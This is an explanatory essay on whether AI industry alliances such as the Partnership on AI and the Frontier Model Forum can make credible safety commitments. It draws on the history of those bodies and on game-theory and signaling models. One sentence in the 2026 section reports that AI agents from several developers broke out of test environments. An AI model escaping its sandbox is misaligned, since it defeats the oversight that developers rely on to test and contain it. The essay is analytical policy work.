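# Can AI industry alliances with mixed incentives make credible safety commitments?

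## AI industry alliances and the promises they make

An industry alliance is a standing body or joint agreement through which competing companies make promises together. The best-known standing bodies in AI are the Partnership on AI, which five technology companies founded in 2016, and the Frontier Model Forum, which four AI developers founded in 2023. The joint agreements include commitments that companies made at the White House in 2023 and 2026 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Most of the promises concern safety. Companies agree to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, tell one another about risks, or let outsiders check their work.

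AI industry alliances make voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law obliges a company to make. A single company can also make such a commitment by publishing a policy, but it can rewrite that policy whenever it likes. In an alliance, each member gives something up on the understanding that its rivals will do the same, and those rivals may object if it backs out. Alliances also often write technical standards, which are agreed specifications of how to do something, such as how to measure the computing power used to train a model, but a standard doesn't commit anyone to following it. A law binds companies whether or not they agreed to it, and courts or regulators can punish those who break it. An alliance can punish its members only if they have given it that power by contract.

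Members also seldom want the same things from an alliance. Ee and O'Brien observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that Meta has let anyone download some of its most advanced models, while most of the other companies in the 2023 White House agreement were warier of doing so. A joint rule against such releases would have hurt Meta far more than the others. Companies have mixed incentives when they gain from some of an alliance's aims and lose from others, or when some gain more than others.

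### From a vague pledge to a checkable one

Suppose the members of an AI industry alliance announce, "We are committed to making sure that our models never help anyone build a biological weapon." Nobody could show that a member had broken this pledge unless an attack occurred. Four additions to the pledge would make it possible to show a breach before any attack.

1. An *objective* is a stated result specific enough that an outsider could say whether the company reached it. "Before releasing a model, each member will test whether it helps people without training in biology to grow a dangerous virus, and will publish the results."
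2. A *deadline* is a date after which non-delivery counts as a broken promise. "Each member will publish its first results by 30 June 2027." Without the date, a company that has published nothing can always reply that the work is under way.
3. *Verification* is a check of compliance by someone other than the company that made the promise. "A laboratory that no member owns will repeat the tests and publish its own results."
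4. A *sanction* is a cost that falls on a member for breaking its promise, such as a fine, expulsion or public naming. "The alliance will name any member that misses the date or fails the laboratory's check, and will expel it after a second failure."

The final version is much easier to check, but it may still be a weak promise. Expulsion deters members only if they value membership. A member that found its model to be dangerous could also publish the result and release the model the same day without breaking the promise. Ee and O'Brien found a similar gap in the 2023 White House commitments, in which the companies did not specify how test results would affect the decision to release a model.

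### Sincerity and credibility

A promise is *sincere* if the company makes it intending to keep it. It is *credible* if outsiders have good reason to expect the company to keep it. People often confuse the two, but a promise can be either one without being the other.

A developer might sincerely promise three months of safety testing before every release, then stop after six weeks because a rival has brought out a comparable model and customers are leaving. Despite the developer's sincerity, the promise was never very credible, because it depended on competitors' behavior, which the developer could not control. Another company might join an alliance for the publicity and hope to do as little as possible. If its largest customers write the alliance's audit into their contracts, skipping the audit will cost the company more than passing it. Outsiders can then predict that the company will pass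 the audit, even if they don't trust its motives.

Intentions are also hard to observe, and a company with thousands of employees may not have one shared intention. The researchers who drafted a pledge may mean it while the executives who approved it see it as easy publicity, and both groups may have left by the time keeping it becomes expensive. Outsiders can at least examine the pledge's wording, the checks on it and the costs attached to it. Sincerity still matters somewhat, because no text covers every case and a company that means its promise is more likely to honour it in cases the text doesn't cover.

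### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google (with its laboratory DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016. TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016) reproduces IBM's press release, in which the founders promised to fund research, publish it under an open licence and recommend best practices on matters such as fairness, privacy and reliability. Corporate and non-corporate members would be equally represented on the board, and the partnership did not intend to lobby governments.

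DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote of the need for "new models of open collaboration and accountability" in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016). Parloff (2016) was more skeptical in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, pointing out that the founding companies were increasingly using AI to compete with one another and that the partnership appeared to be meant, at least in part, to calm public fears. Both accounts could be true. Apple joined in January 2017, and by 2019 the Partnership had more than 100 member organisations from industry, academia and civil society, according to History of Information's *The Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society is Founded*.

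Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, was one of the civil-society members. It had joined with reservations. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it called ethical principles only a first step and said governments must match them with binding safeguards. It resigned about a year later, in October 2020. Access Now told the Partnership's leaders that civil society's role there was shrinking, and that it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitude or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted outright bans on some technologies, including facial recognition for mass surveillance, and recognised that the Partnership's publications would never support such bans.

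The disagreement over banning facial recognition is weak evidence of bad faith, since a body that included makers of the technology was never likely to call for a ban. The complaint about influence is more serious, though it rests on one member's account after a single year. Even if Access Now was right, it had not shown that the Partnership broke a promise, because the founders had promised only research and recommendations, not that any company would act on them.

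### The 2023 White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They addressed the safety and security of the most powerful models more directly than the Partnership had. Ee and O'Brien thought the commitments significant but questioned how much force they would have without legislation.

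Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, a body for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the text of the joint announcement, lists four objectives: advancing safety research, identifying best practices, sharing knowledge with governments and others, and supporting uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The founders planned to focus early on a public library of tests and benchmarks, and promised an advisory board "over the coming months".

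Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. To join, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish its guidelines for handling them, and show that it has internal reviews that could delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. The Forum's *Membership* page lists these conditions but gives no procedure for dealing with a member that stops meeting them. Outsiders have less say in the Forum than in the Partnership on AI. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, representatives of the member companies make up the operating board, and member fees pay for the work. Like the Partnership at its founding, the Forum says it does not lobby.

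The Frontier Model Forum has a modest budget for a group that includes four of the world's largest companies. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors also set up a $12 million AI Safety Fund. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in its second round, in November 2025. One grantee built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses.

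Most of the Frontier Model Forum's visible output is written guidance. By the end of July 2026, its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on topics from red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) to when a model's knowledge of biology should trigger extra safeguards. The Forum has since added a scheme for rating jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) and is taking public comments on it until 21 December 2026.

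Members also signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that they have exchanged such information, including collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much each company shared.

The Forum has delivered a fair amount of what it announced in 2023, including research money, guidance and the exchange of information. Other parts of the plan have gone less well. By September 2024 the Forum had dropped climate and cancer from its stated aims, though this may not have mattered much for safety. Its list of publications includes no public library of tests, although the fund paid for some tests. The clearest delay is in setting up the advisory board, because the founders had given a rough date for it. In September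 2024 the Forum still described the board as a future plan, and the annual report of December 2025 lists six company representatives on the operating board but no advisory board.

The best-practice briefs the Forum delivered may well improve how members work, but readers cannot learn from them which members follow the advice.

### From Seoul to the agreements of autumn 2026

At an intergovernmental AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which state the model capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when it finds them. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* credits Seoul with securing commitments on risk thresholds and capability evaluations, and faults the next summit, in Paris, for ignoring them.

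A new round of promises came in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) broke out of test environments. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed such failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and for leading developers to agree on common safety standards. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued instead that developers already have strong incentives of their own to move at a safe pace. Amodei had also asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that rivals could coordinate. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, which could help leading companies shut out challengers.

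On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). They are modelling it on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Sources told The Information that by late September the companies planned to go ahead without that oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027 (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

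The proposed authority would set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and work out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, according to 李's Chinese-language summary of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The summary also includes a doubt raised by someone who had been involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work, who said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by founding another organisation. The authority was still a plan in early December 2026.

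Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI) with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a supervising committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirement, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. About two months later, a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire their external auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

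### The question and the evidence

Google has taken part in every one of these ventures from 2016 onwards, and Meta in all but the planned authority. After a decade of promises from many of the same companies, outsiders need a way to judge whether they will keep the next one and how their competing business interests affect the odds. One reason for doubt is that the largest AI companies weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful, according to a July 2026 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But retreats by individual companies do not show whether an alliance could hold its members to better-designed promises.

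Several kinds of evidence help show whether AI industry alliances can make credible safety commitments. Game theory describes when rivals have reason to keep a joint promise, and researchers can compare the results of long-running voluntary programmes in industries from nuclear power to stockbroking. For AI, the evidence includes the agreements, compliance scorecards, members' lobbying, and a few cases in which keeping a promise would have meant giving up something a company wanted.

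## How game theory explains when rivals keep a joint promise

Suppose two AI companies promise each other to test every new model for three months before releasing it. Each generation of models is one round. If both keep the promise, each earns a profit of 3 points per round. If both break it, each earns 1, because accidents drive customers away. If only one breaks it, that company reaches the market first and earns 5, while its rival earns 0.

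| A company's profit in one round | Rival keeps the promise | Rival breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the promise | 3 | 0 |
| Company breaks the promise | 5 | 1 |

Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, a company does better by breaking the promise whatever its rival does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival keeps the promise and 1 instead of 0 if the rival breaks it. Both companies can work this out, so both break the promise and get 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had kept it. Even a sincere company that keeps its word gets 0 if its rival breaks the promise.

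### When the same rivals meet again

AI companies release models repeatedly, so a company that breaks a joint promise may lose its rival's cooperation later. Under a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger, each company keeps the promise until it catches the other breaking it, then breaks it from then on.

Whether this threat is enough depends on two numbers. The first is the discount factor, d, which is the value today of a point of profit in the next round. A patient company might have a d of 0.9, and a company desperate for cash a d of 0.4. The second, q, is the chance that the rival detects a breach in any one round.

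A company that always keeps the promise earns 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A cheat earns 5 in the first round. With probability q its rival finds out, and from the next round on both companies earn 1 per round, a stream worth 1/(1 − d). With probability 1 − q the rival notices nothing, and the cheat faces the same prospects as before. If V is the total value of cheating, then

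V = 5 + d × [q/(1 − d) + (1 − q) × V].

Keeping the promise pays if 3/(1 − d) is at least as large as V. Solving for V and multiplying out gives 3(1 − d + dq) ≥ 5(1 − d) + dq, which simplifies to

d ≥ 1/(1 + q).

If detection is certain, a company needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. If the rival catches a breach only a quarter of the time, the threshold rises to 0.8. With no detection at all, no company is patient enough. A company that plans to cheat once and then behave faces the same threshold. (The calculation assumes that the victim can't infer the breach from its own poor sales. If it can, q is higher.)

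Verification can therefore make a promise more credible even when the inspector cannot punish anyone, as long as the inspector tells the other members what happened.

The thresholds also depend on the payoffs. In general, d must be at least G/(G + qL), where G is what a company gains in a round by cheating and L is what it loses per round once cooperation has collapsed. Both are 2 in the example. If one company has mixed incentives and earns only 2 from mutual restraint, perhaps because its business depends on fast releases, its G is 3 and its L is 1. It then needs a d of at least 0.75 if cheating is always detected, and about 0.92 if q is 0.25. Its partner's thresholds are still 0.5 and 0.8, but the promise holds only if both companies have reason to keep it.

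The victim's payoff of 0 doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters at the start, when a company doesn't know whether its rival will cooperate. If d is 0.8 and detection is certain, keeping the promise is worth 15 against a rival that follows the grim trigger and 4 against one that always cheats, while cheating is worth 9 and 5 respectively. A company should then keep the promise if it thinks there is at least a one-in-seven chance that its rival will too. If the victim of a breach lost 5 points in that round instead of getting 0, that chance would have to be at least 50%.

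Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, reached a similar list of conditions without a formal model in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that AI companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust one another, share large gains from cooperating and large losses from failing to, risk little when a rival doesn't reciprocate, and gain little by cheating. They assumed that companies care only about profit, which they considered a pessimistic simplification. They also conceded that being first may be worth less than people think, since later companies can learn from the first one's research and mistakes. In the example, if a company that broke the promise alone earned 2.5 instead of 5, a company that trusted its rival would keep the promise even in a single round.

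The grim trigger has two weaknesses as a way to enforce a safety alliance. After a breach, both companies would earn more by resuming cooperation than by punishing each other forever, and a company that expects forgiveness has less to fear from cheating. The punishment is also dangerous, because one company answers another's untested release with an untested release of its own. An alliance that can fine or expel a member has a safer way to respond.

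### Races with a last round

The threat of losing future cooperation deters cheating only if there is future cooperation to lose. Suppose both companies know that the tenth generation of models will be the last. Neither has anything to lose by cheating in the tenth generation, so both will cheat. Cooperation in the tenth is then lost whatever they do in the ninth, so both cheat in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the first.

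An uncertain ending is less destructive. If there is a 20% chance after each round that the race is over, a company with a discount factor of 0.9 behaves as if the factor were 0.72. That is still high enough to sustain the promise when detection is certain, but not when q is 0.25. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which analyzes agreements between countries to restrain AI, applies the same reasoning in reverse and argues that the parties may find it easier to agree if they expect to renew the agreement many times.

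A winner-take-all race shortens the future and also raises the reward for breaking the promise. If the lone breaker in the example could win 21 points instead of 5, a company would need a d of at least 0.9 to keep the promise even if detection were certain, and 0.97 if q were 0.25. Nobody knows whether AI is such a race. Askell and colleagues thought companies might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead.

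*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the winner-take-all case, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, runs from 0, if they don't mind a rival winning, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

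When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), or 1 if that is smaller. With μ at 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to zero for two teams and 60% for five. An alliance might plausibly reduce enmity, and Armstrong and colleagues suggested doing so by sharing technology, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

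Their least intuitive result is that the risk in the two-team race rises from 50% to 67% if both teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. This result depends on the teams choosing only once, so it is not a general argument against verification. What the teams learn can tempt them to cut safety, and they have no later round in which to punish or reward a rival.

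Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that splitting the same resources among more companies raises the risk. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. Once the market passes a critical size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. They found that commitment devices, which bind a company to its earlier promise, can sometimes improve welfare.

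### Models in which companies can slow down

The most useful recent models let companies watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each company can develop AI at any speed from zero to full, while safety research advances at a constant speed, g, a fraction of full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the most capable AI model stays within what safety research can handle. Once it moves beyond that, a disaster could strike at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety research does.

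A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate, β, with its rival's. What happens depends on the rate of disaster, averaged in a particular way over the course of a race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing can't last, because racing forever pays a company better than joint pacing, however its rival responds.
- Between that figure and (1 − g)α, both pacing and racing can sustain themselves.
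- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can still sustain itself, but a race in which both companies always go at full speed cannot.

In one of their numerical examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The disaster rate of 0.9 falls between them, so both companies would do better if both paced. Yet a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races too. That difference, though only about 1.5%, is enough to make slowing down alone a mistake. An alliance could help a lot in this middle range, since its members would already prefer mutual restraint and would mainly need confidence in one another.

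That confidence depends on what companies can see. Fudenberg and Koh extended the model to cover companies that keep new AI models secret until release. A company can then race unnoticed and build a lead that its rival cannot erase by retaliating. In the middle range, and if the disaster rate never climbs too high, pacing survives only when the delay between development and release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts such as those from the non-profit METR who follow a company's internal research. In the simpler game, this corresponds to raising q.

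Transparency has a less obvious drawback in an earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In it, companies can only continue or stop for good, and each learns of the other's stop after a random delay. Each company also suspects its rival may be the kind that never stops. With one set of illustrative values, endless racing can sustain itself if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, even when both companies know the other is rational.

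Now suppose each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units, the companies can still agree to stop together on a set date. If it is somewhat shorter, that agreement fails, because each prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first and relying on a quick response becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units. When trust is very low, partial transparency could therefore do more harm than none. This result is fairly specific to irreversible stops, because a company that can restart has less reason to wait for proof before slowing down.

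All these results depend on how dangerous the companies believe AI to be. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race in which, in a single round, two unsafe companies earn 2 points each and two safe ones earn 1 each, so there is no dilemma because both would rather be unsafe. Over the whole race, however, two safe companies can expect 59 points each, while two unsafe ones can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety becomes the better outcome once the risk of disaster passes about 13%. An executive who puts the risk at 5% and another who puts it at 30% will therefore disagree about whether a joint promise would benefit them, even if their businesses are identical.

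### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

In the models so far, companies punish a rival mainly by racing. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies an arrangement closer to an actual alliance, in which companies choose whether to sign an agreement and accept a sanction if they break it.

Two developers compete over many rounds for a large prize. Safe development costs more and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe development proceeds at a higher speed, s, and may end in a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. When s is 1.5, developers do better collectively by taking the risk if the chance of disaster is below 33%, and they learn to develop safely without any agreement if it is above 78%. Between those two levels, they face a dilemma because they would be better off if everyone were safe but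 drift towards unsafe development.

The researchers then let developers commit to safety before they start. An agreement takes effect only if both sign. If a signatory breaks it, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A partner that punishes also loses some of its own speed. Developers that refuse to sign may take risks without punishment. The researchers simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most.

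Commitments worked well in this setting. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most common strategy was to sign, develop safely and punish partners that cheated. In the low-risk zone, most developers openly declined to sign, which left them free to take worthwhile risks that a system punishing all unsafe development discouraged. An outside institution produced similar results. But sanctions had to be effective. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed intending to break the agreement. Members could do the same in an alliance without effective sanctions.

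The weakest part of the model is its measure of what is good for everyone. Han and colleagues add up the developers' payoffs, and a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, which is why a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If a disaster also hurt the public, the range of conditions in which risk-taking is desirable would shrink, perhaps to nothing, and leaving companies free not to sign would look much less attractive. The model also assumes that signatories can tell who cheated, which is the hardest part of verifying a safety promise about work inside a rival's laboratory.

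Other simplifications affect most of this literature. The same group acknowledges in a review, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), that their models allow only completely safe or completely unsafe development, whereas in practice a company can shorten its tests by a week or interpret a result generously. Many of the models have only two companies, but *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the race to any number, with each company's revenue falling as more rivals speed up. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes governments, but uses illustrative values for what countries want and doesn't work out how companies and their governments would influence one another.

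Models like these can show that faster detection or a smaller first-mover advantage makes a promise easier to keep under stated assumptions, but not whether any particular alliance's incentives are strong enough to sustain one. Outsiders don't know how heavily Google or Meta discounts future profits, or how likely either is to catch the other cheating, and a company's own executives may disagree about both. When racing and restraint are both stable outcomes, the mathematics alone can't predict which will occur. History, leadership and the wording of an agreement might affect the outcome, and researchers have to study those directly.

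### Why companies join in the first place

A company also has to decide whether to make a joint promise at all. Most theories of that decision come from research on chemical makers and other polluting industries.

One theory is that companies cooperate to protect a shared reputation because none can protect it alone. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share prices of other chemical companies fell too. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, uses the case to explain the "reputation commons", an idea he developed with Andrew King and Michael Barnett. When outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, they blame the whole industry for one member's accident. The industry's reputation is therefore a common resource that benefits every company but that any one of them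 can damage.

A shared reputation also encourages free riding, in which a company enjoys the benefits of an alliance without keeping its promises. Suppose each of ten companies can spend 2 points on safety, and each one that does improves the industry's reputation enough to give all ten half a point. If all ten spend the money, each receives 5 points and is 3 points better off. But a company that stops spending saves 2 points and loses only 0.5, so each has a reason to leave the spending to the other nine.

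Some companies may contribute anyway. Lenox cites work by Segerson and Dawson showing that a company will take part if it expects the effort to collapse without it and if taking part would cost less than the regulation or protests that would follow. This reasoning should favor small alliances. If one of the three companies planning the standards authority for frontier AI dropped out, it could hardly expect the other two to carry on unchanged.

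The reputation theory may also fit AI less well because people who follow AI can easily tell Anthropic from Meta, so a company with a recognisable name can build a reputation for safety by itself. Yet a law passed after one developer's accident would probably bind all developers. Companies can also protect their reputations by reassuring the public. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the chemical industry's joint programme raised companies' share prices by reducing public concern. Companies can profit from this whether or not their plants have become safer.

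The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared voluntary programmes to clubs. A club gives its members something it can withhold from everyone else, such as a label that customers trust. This reduces free riding, because a company has to join and follow the rules to get the benefit. It also makes expulsion a penalty, because an expelled member loses the benefit. Members of the Frontier Model Forum get a benefit of this kind by exchanging jailbreaks and threat information. But a label is worth having only while outsiders believe that the club enforces its rules.

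If a club doesn't enforce its members' promises, it may attract the wrong members. Suppose that joining costs 1 point. A careful company gains only half a point from the label, since its customers already trust it, while a careless company gains 2 points because the label protects it from criticism. Only the careless company joins. This is adverse selection, a problem that Lenox and Jennifer Nash examined in trade association programmes. Suppose instead that auditors check every member, and that the only cost of joining is meeting the standard, which costs the careful company 0.3 points and the careless one 4. Now only the careful company joins, so outsiders can infer from its membership that it is careful.

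Members can also become careless after joining, because the protection of membership gives them less reason to keep spending on safety. Economists call this moral hazard. Lenox doubts that peer pressure is enough to prevent either problem and argues for explicit sanctions. He acknowledges that sanctions are limited, since antitrust law restricts what competitors may do to one another and a member facing punishment can leave.

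Companies may also promise restraint to prevent a law. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), citizens have to spend time and money to win regulation, and companies can avert the campaign by voluntarily doing some of what citizens want. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 points to the public and campaigning for it would cost 4. If companies voluntarily deliver safety worth 6, the law would add only 4 more points, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile. The public nets 6 points either way. If companies offer 7 to make sure citizens don't campaign, the public is better off than it would have been with the law, and the companies may still prefer this to stricter regulation.

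The public can lose if it overestimates what the companies will deliver. If citizens give up their campaign for a promise they value at 6, and it turns out to be worth 2, they are 4 points worse off than if they had fought for the law. There is some evidence that people settle for modest promises. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, which gives companies a reason to make such promises jointly.

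Lobbying can also change the result. The economists de Bettignies and Robinson describe companies that lobby for inefficient rules and then profit from behaving better than those rules require. In their model, corporate responsibility can raise or lower social welfare, depending on the cost of capturing the political process. A company that joined an alliance only to avoid a law has little reason to keep paying for safety if the threat of regulation fades and citizens would have to restart their campaign from nothing.

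## What signing, deadlines and objectives reveal about sincerity

A company knows whether it means a promise, but outsiders have to infer this from what it says and does. Economists developed much of the theory about this problem by studying hiring, where applicants know more about their own abilities than employers do.

### When talk is cheap

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the term in its title for messages that require no sacrifice to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified by listeners. A signature on a pledge with no deadline, check or penalty nearly fits this description.

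Cheap talk can still be informative. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, an employer wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an easier one if it is low, and Sally wants the same. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can just ask her. In another example, Sally prefers the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better. She would claim high ability either way, so the employer learns nothing by asking.

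Careful and careless AI companies both want the public to think they are careful. If a safety pledge requires nothing of the companies that sign it, both kinds will sign, and the list of signatories won't help anyone tell them apart.

Many real cases fall between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker who is tempted to exaggerate can still convey some information, but only in coarse terms. Suppose a company's models have a safety level between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and the company wants a government agency to believe the level is 0.1 higher than it is. It doesn't want to exaggerate further, because the agency would then give it work its models can't do safely.

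If the agency believed exact figures, the company would inflate them. But the agency can believe a company that says only whether its level is above or below 0.3. The agency then assumes the middle of the stated range, 0.65 or 0.15. A company at 0.2 wants the agency to believe 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it tells the truth. If the company wanted to exaggerate by only 0.01, it could credibly report one of up to seven ranges. If it wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the agency could learn nothing from its statements. Vague wording can therefore be an honest result of mixed incentives.

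Farrell and Rabin propose two tests of whether to believe a promise about future behavior. A promise is self-signaling if a company wants others to believe it only when the company intends to keep it. It is self-committing if the company has a reason to keep it once others believe it. A promise to test models for three months fails both when rivals interact only once, because each company wants the other to hold back whether or not it plans to do so itself.

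Among patient rivals who meet repeatedly, the same promise can become self-committing. It usually still isn't self-signaling, because a company that plans to cheat also wants its rivals to believe its promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that nobody should believe promises of this kind. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the force of his argument but suspected that talk would help anyway, and noted that antitrust law discourages competitors from even talking about prices. A signing ceremony might therefore help rivals coordinate even if it doesn't help outsiders tell which of them are sincere.

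### What makes a signal costly

A costly signal is an action that a company would find too expensive if it did not mean to keep its word. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which examines when employers can learn about applicants from their qualifications. An expensive qualification distinguishes able applicants only if they can get it with less money or effort than others can. Otherwise, everyone will make the same choice about whether to get it.

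In Spence's numerical example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would be left with 0.5 if they got the education, so they take the wage of 1 instead. More productive workers are left with 1.25, so they get the education. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in this model.

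Paying the Frontier Model Forum's membership fees is very weak evidence that a company is sincere about safety, because the fees are the same for careless and careful companies and are trivial for a company of Google's size. Passing an outside audit is stronger evidence because it is harder for a careless company.

Signals can also be wasteful. If half of Spence's workers are in each group, the employer would pay everyone the average of 1.5 if nobody signaled. With signaling, they end up with 1 and 1.25, so both groups are worse off. AI companies could likewise spend money proving they are careful when it would have done more good if spent on safety research. An audit has an advantage over education in Spence's example, though, because it may uncover a problem that the company then fixes.

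Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They distinguished four kinds of costly signal.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | An example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it backs down from a public commitment | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Large investments in testing facilities |
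| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the money through later actions | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

Most alliance promises, such as a public commitment to test models, are attempts to tie hands. They are credible only if customers, employees or officials would penalize a company for backing down. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) classified signals between states into four kinds, including tying hands, and tested them in experiments. Each kind could improve credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. It is uncertain whether the same holds for companies, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments.

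Outsiders can also disagree about whether an action was costly. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company had concluded that the model's hacking abilities made a broad release irresponsible, and it gave access only to selected partners. That looks like a sacrifice of revenue, but after Anthropic put a model with added guardrails on general sale, Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accused it of having "played the media like a fiddle". To choose between these readings, an outsider would have to judge whether a company that cared only about profit would also have held the model back, which is more likely the more publicity and business the restriction brought in.

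### What a missed deadline reveals

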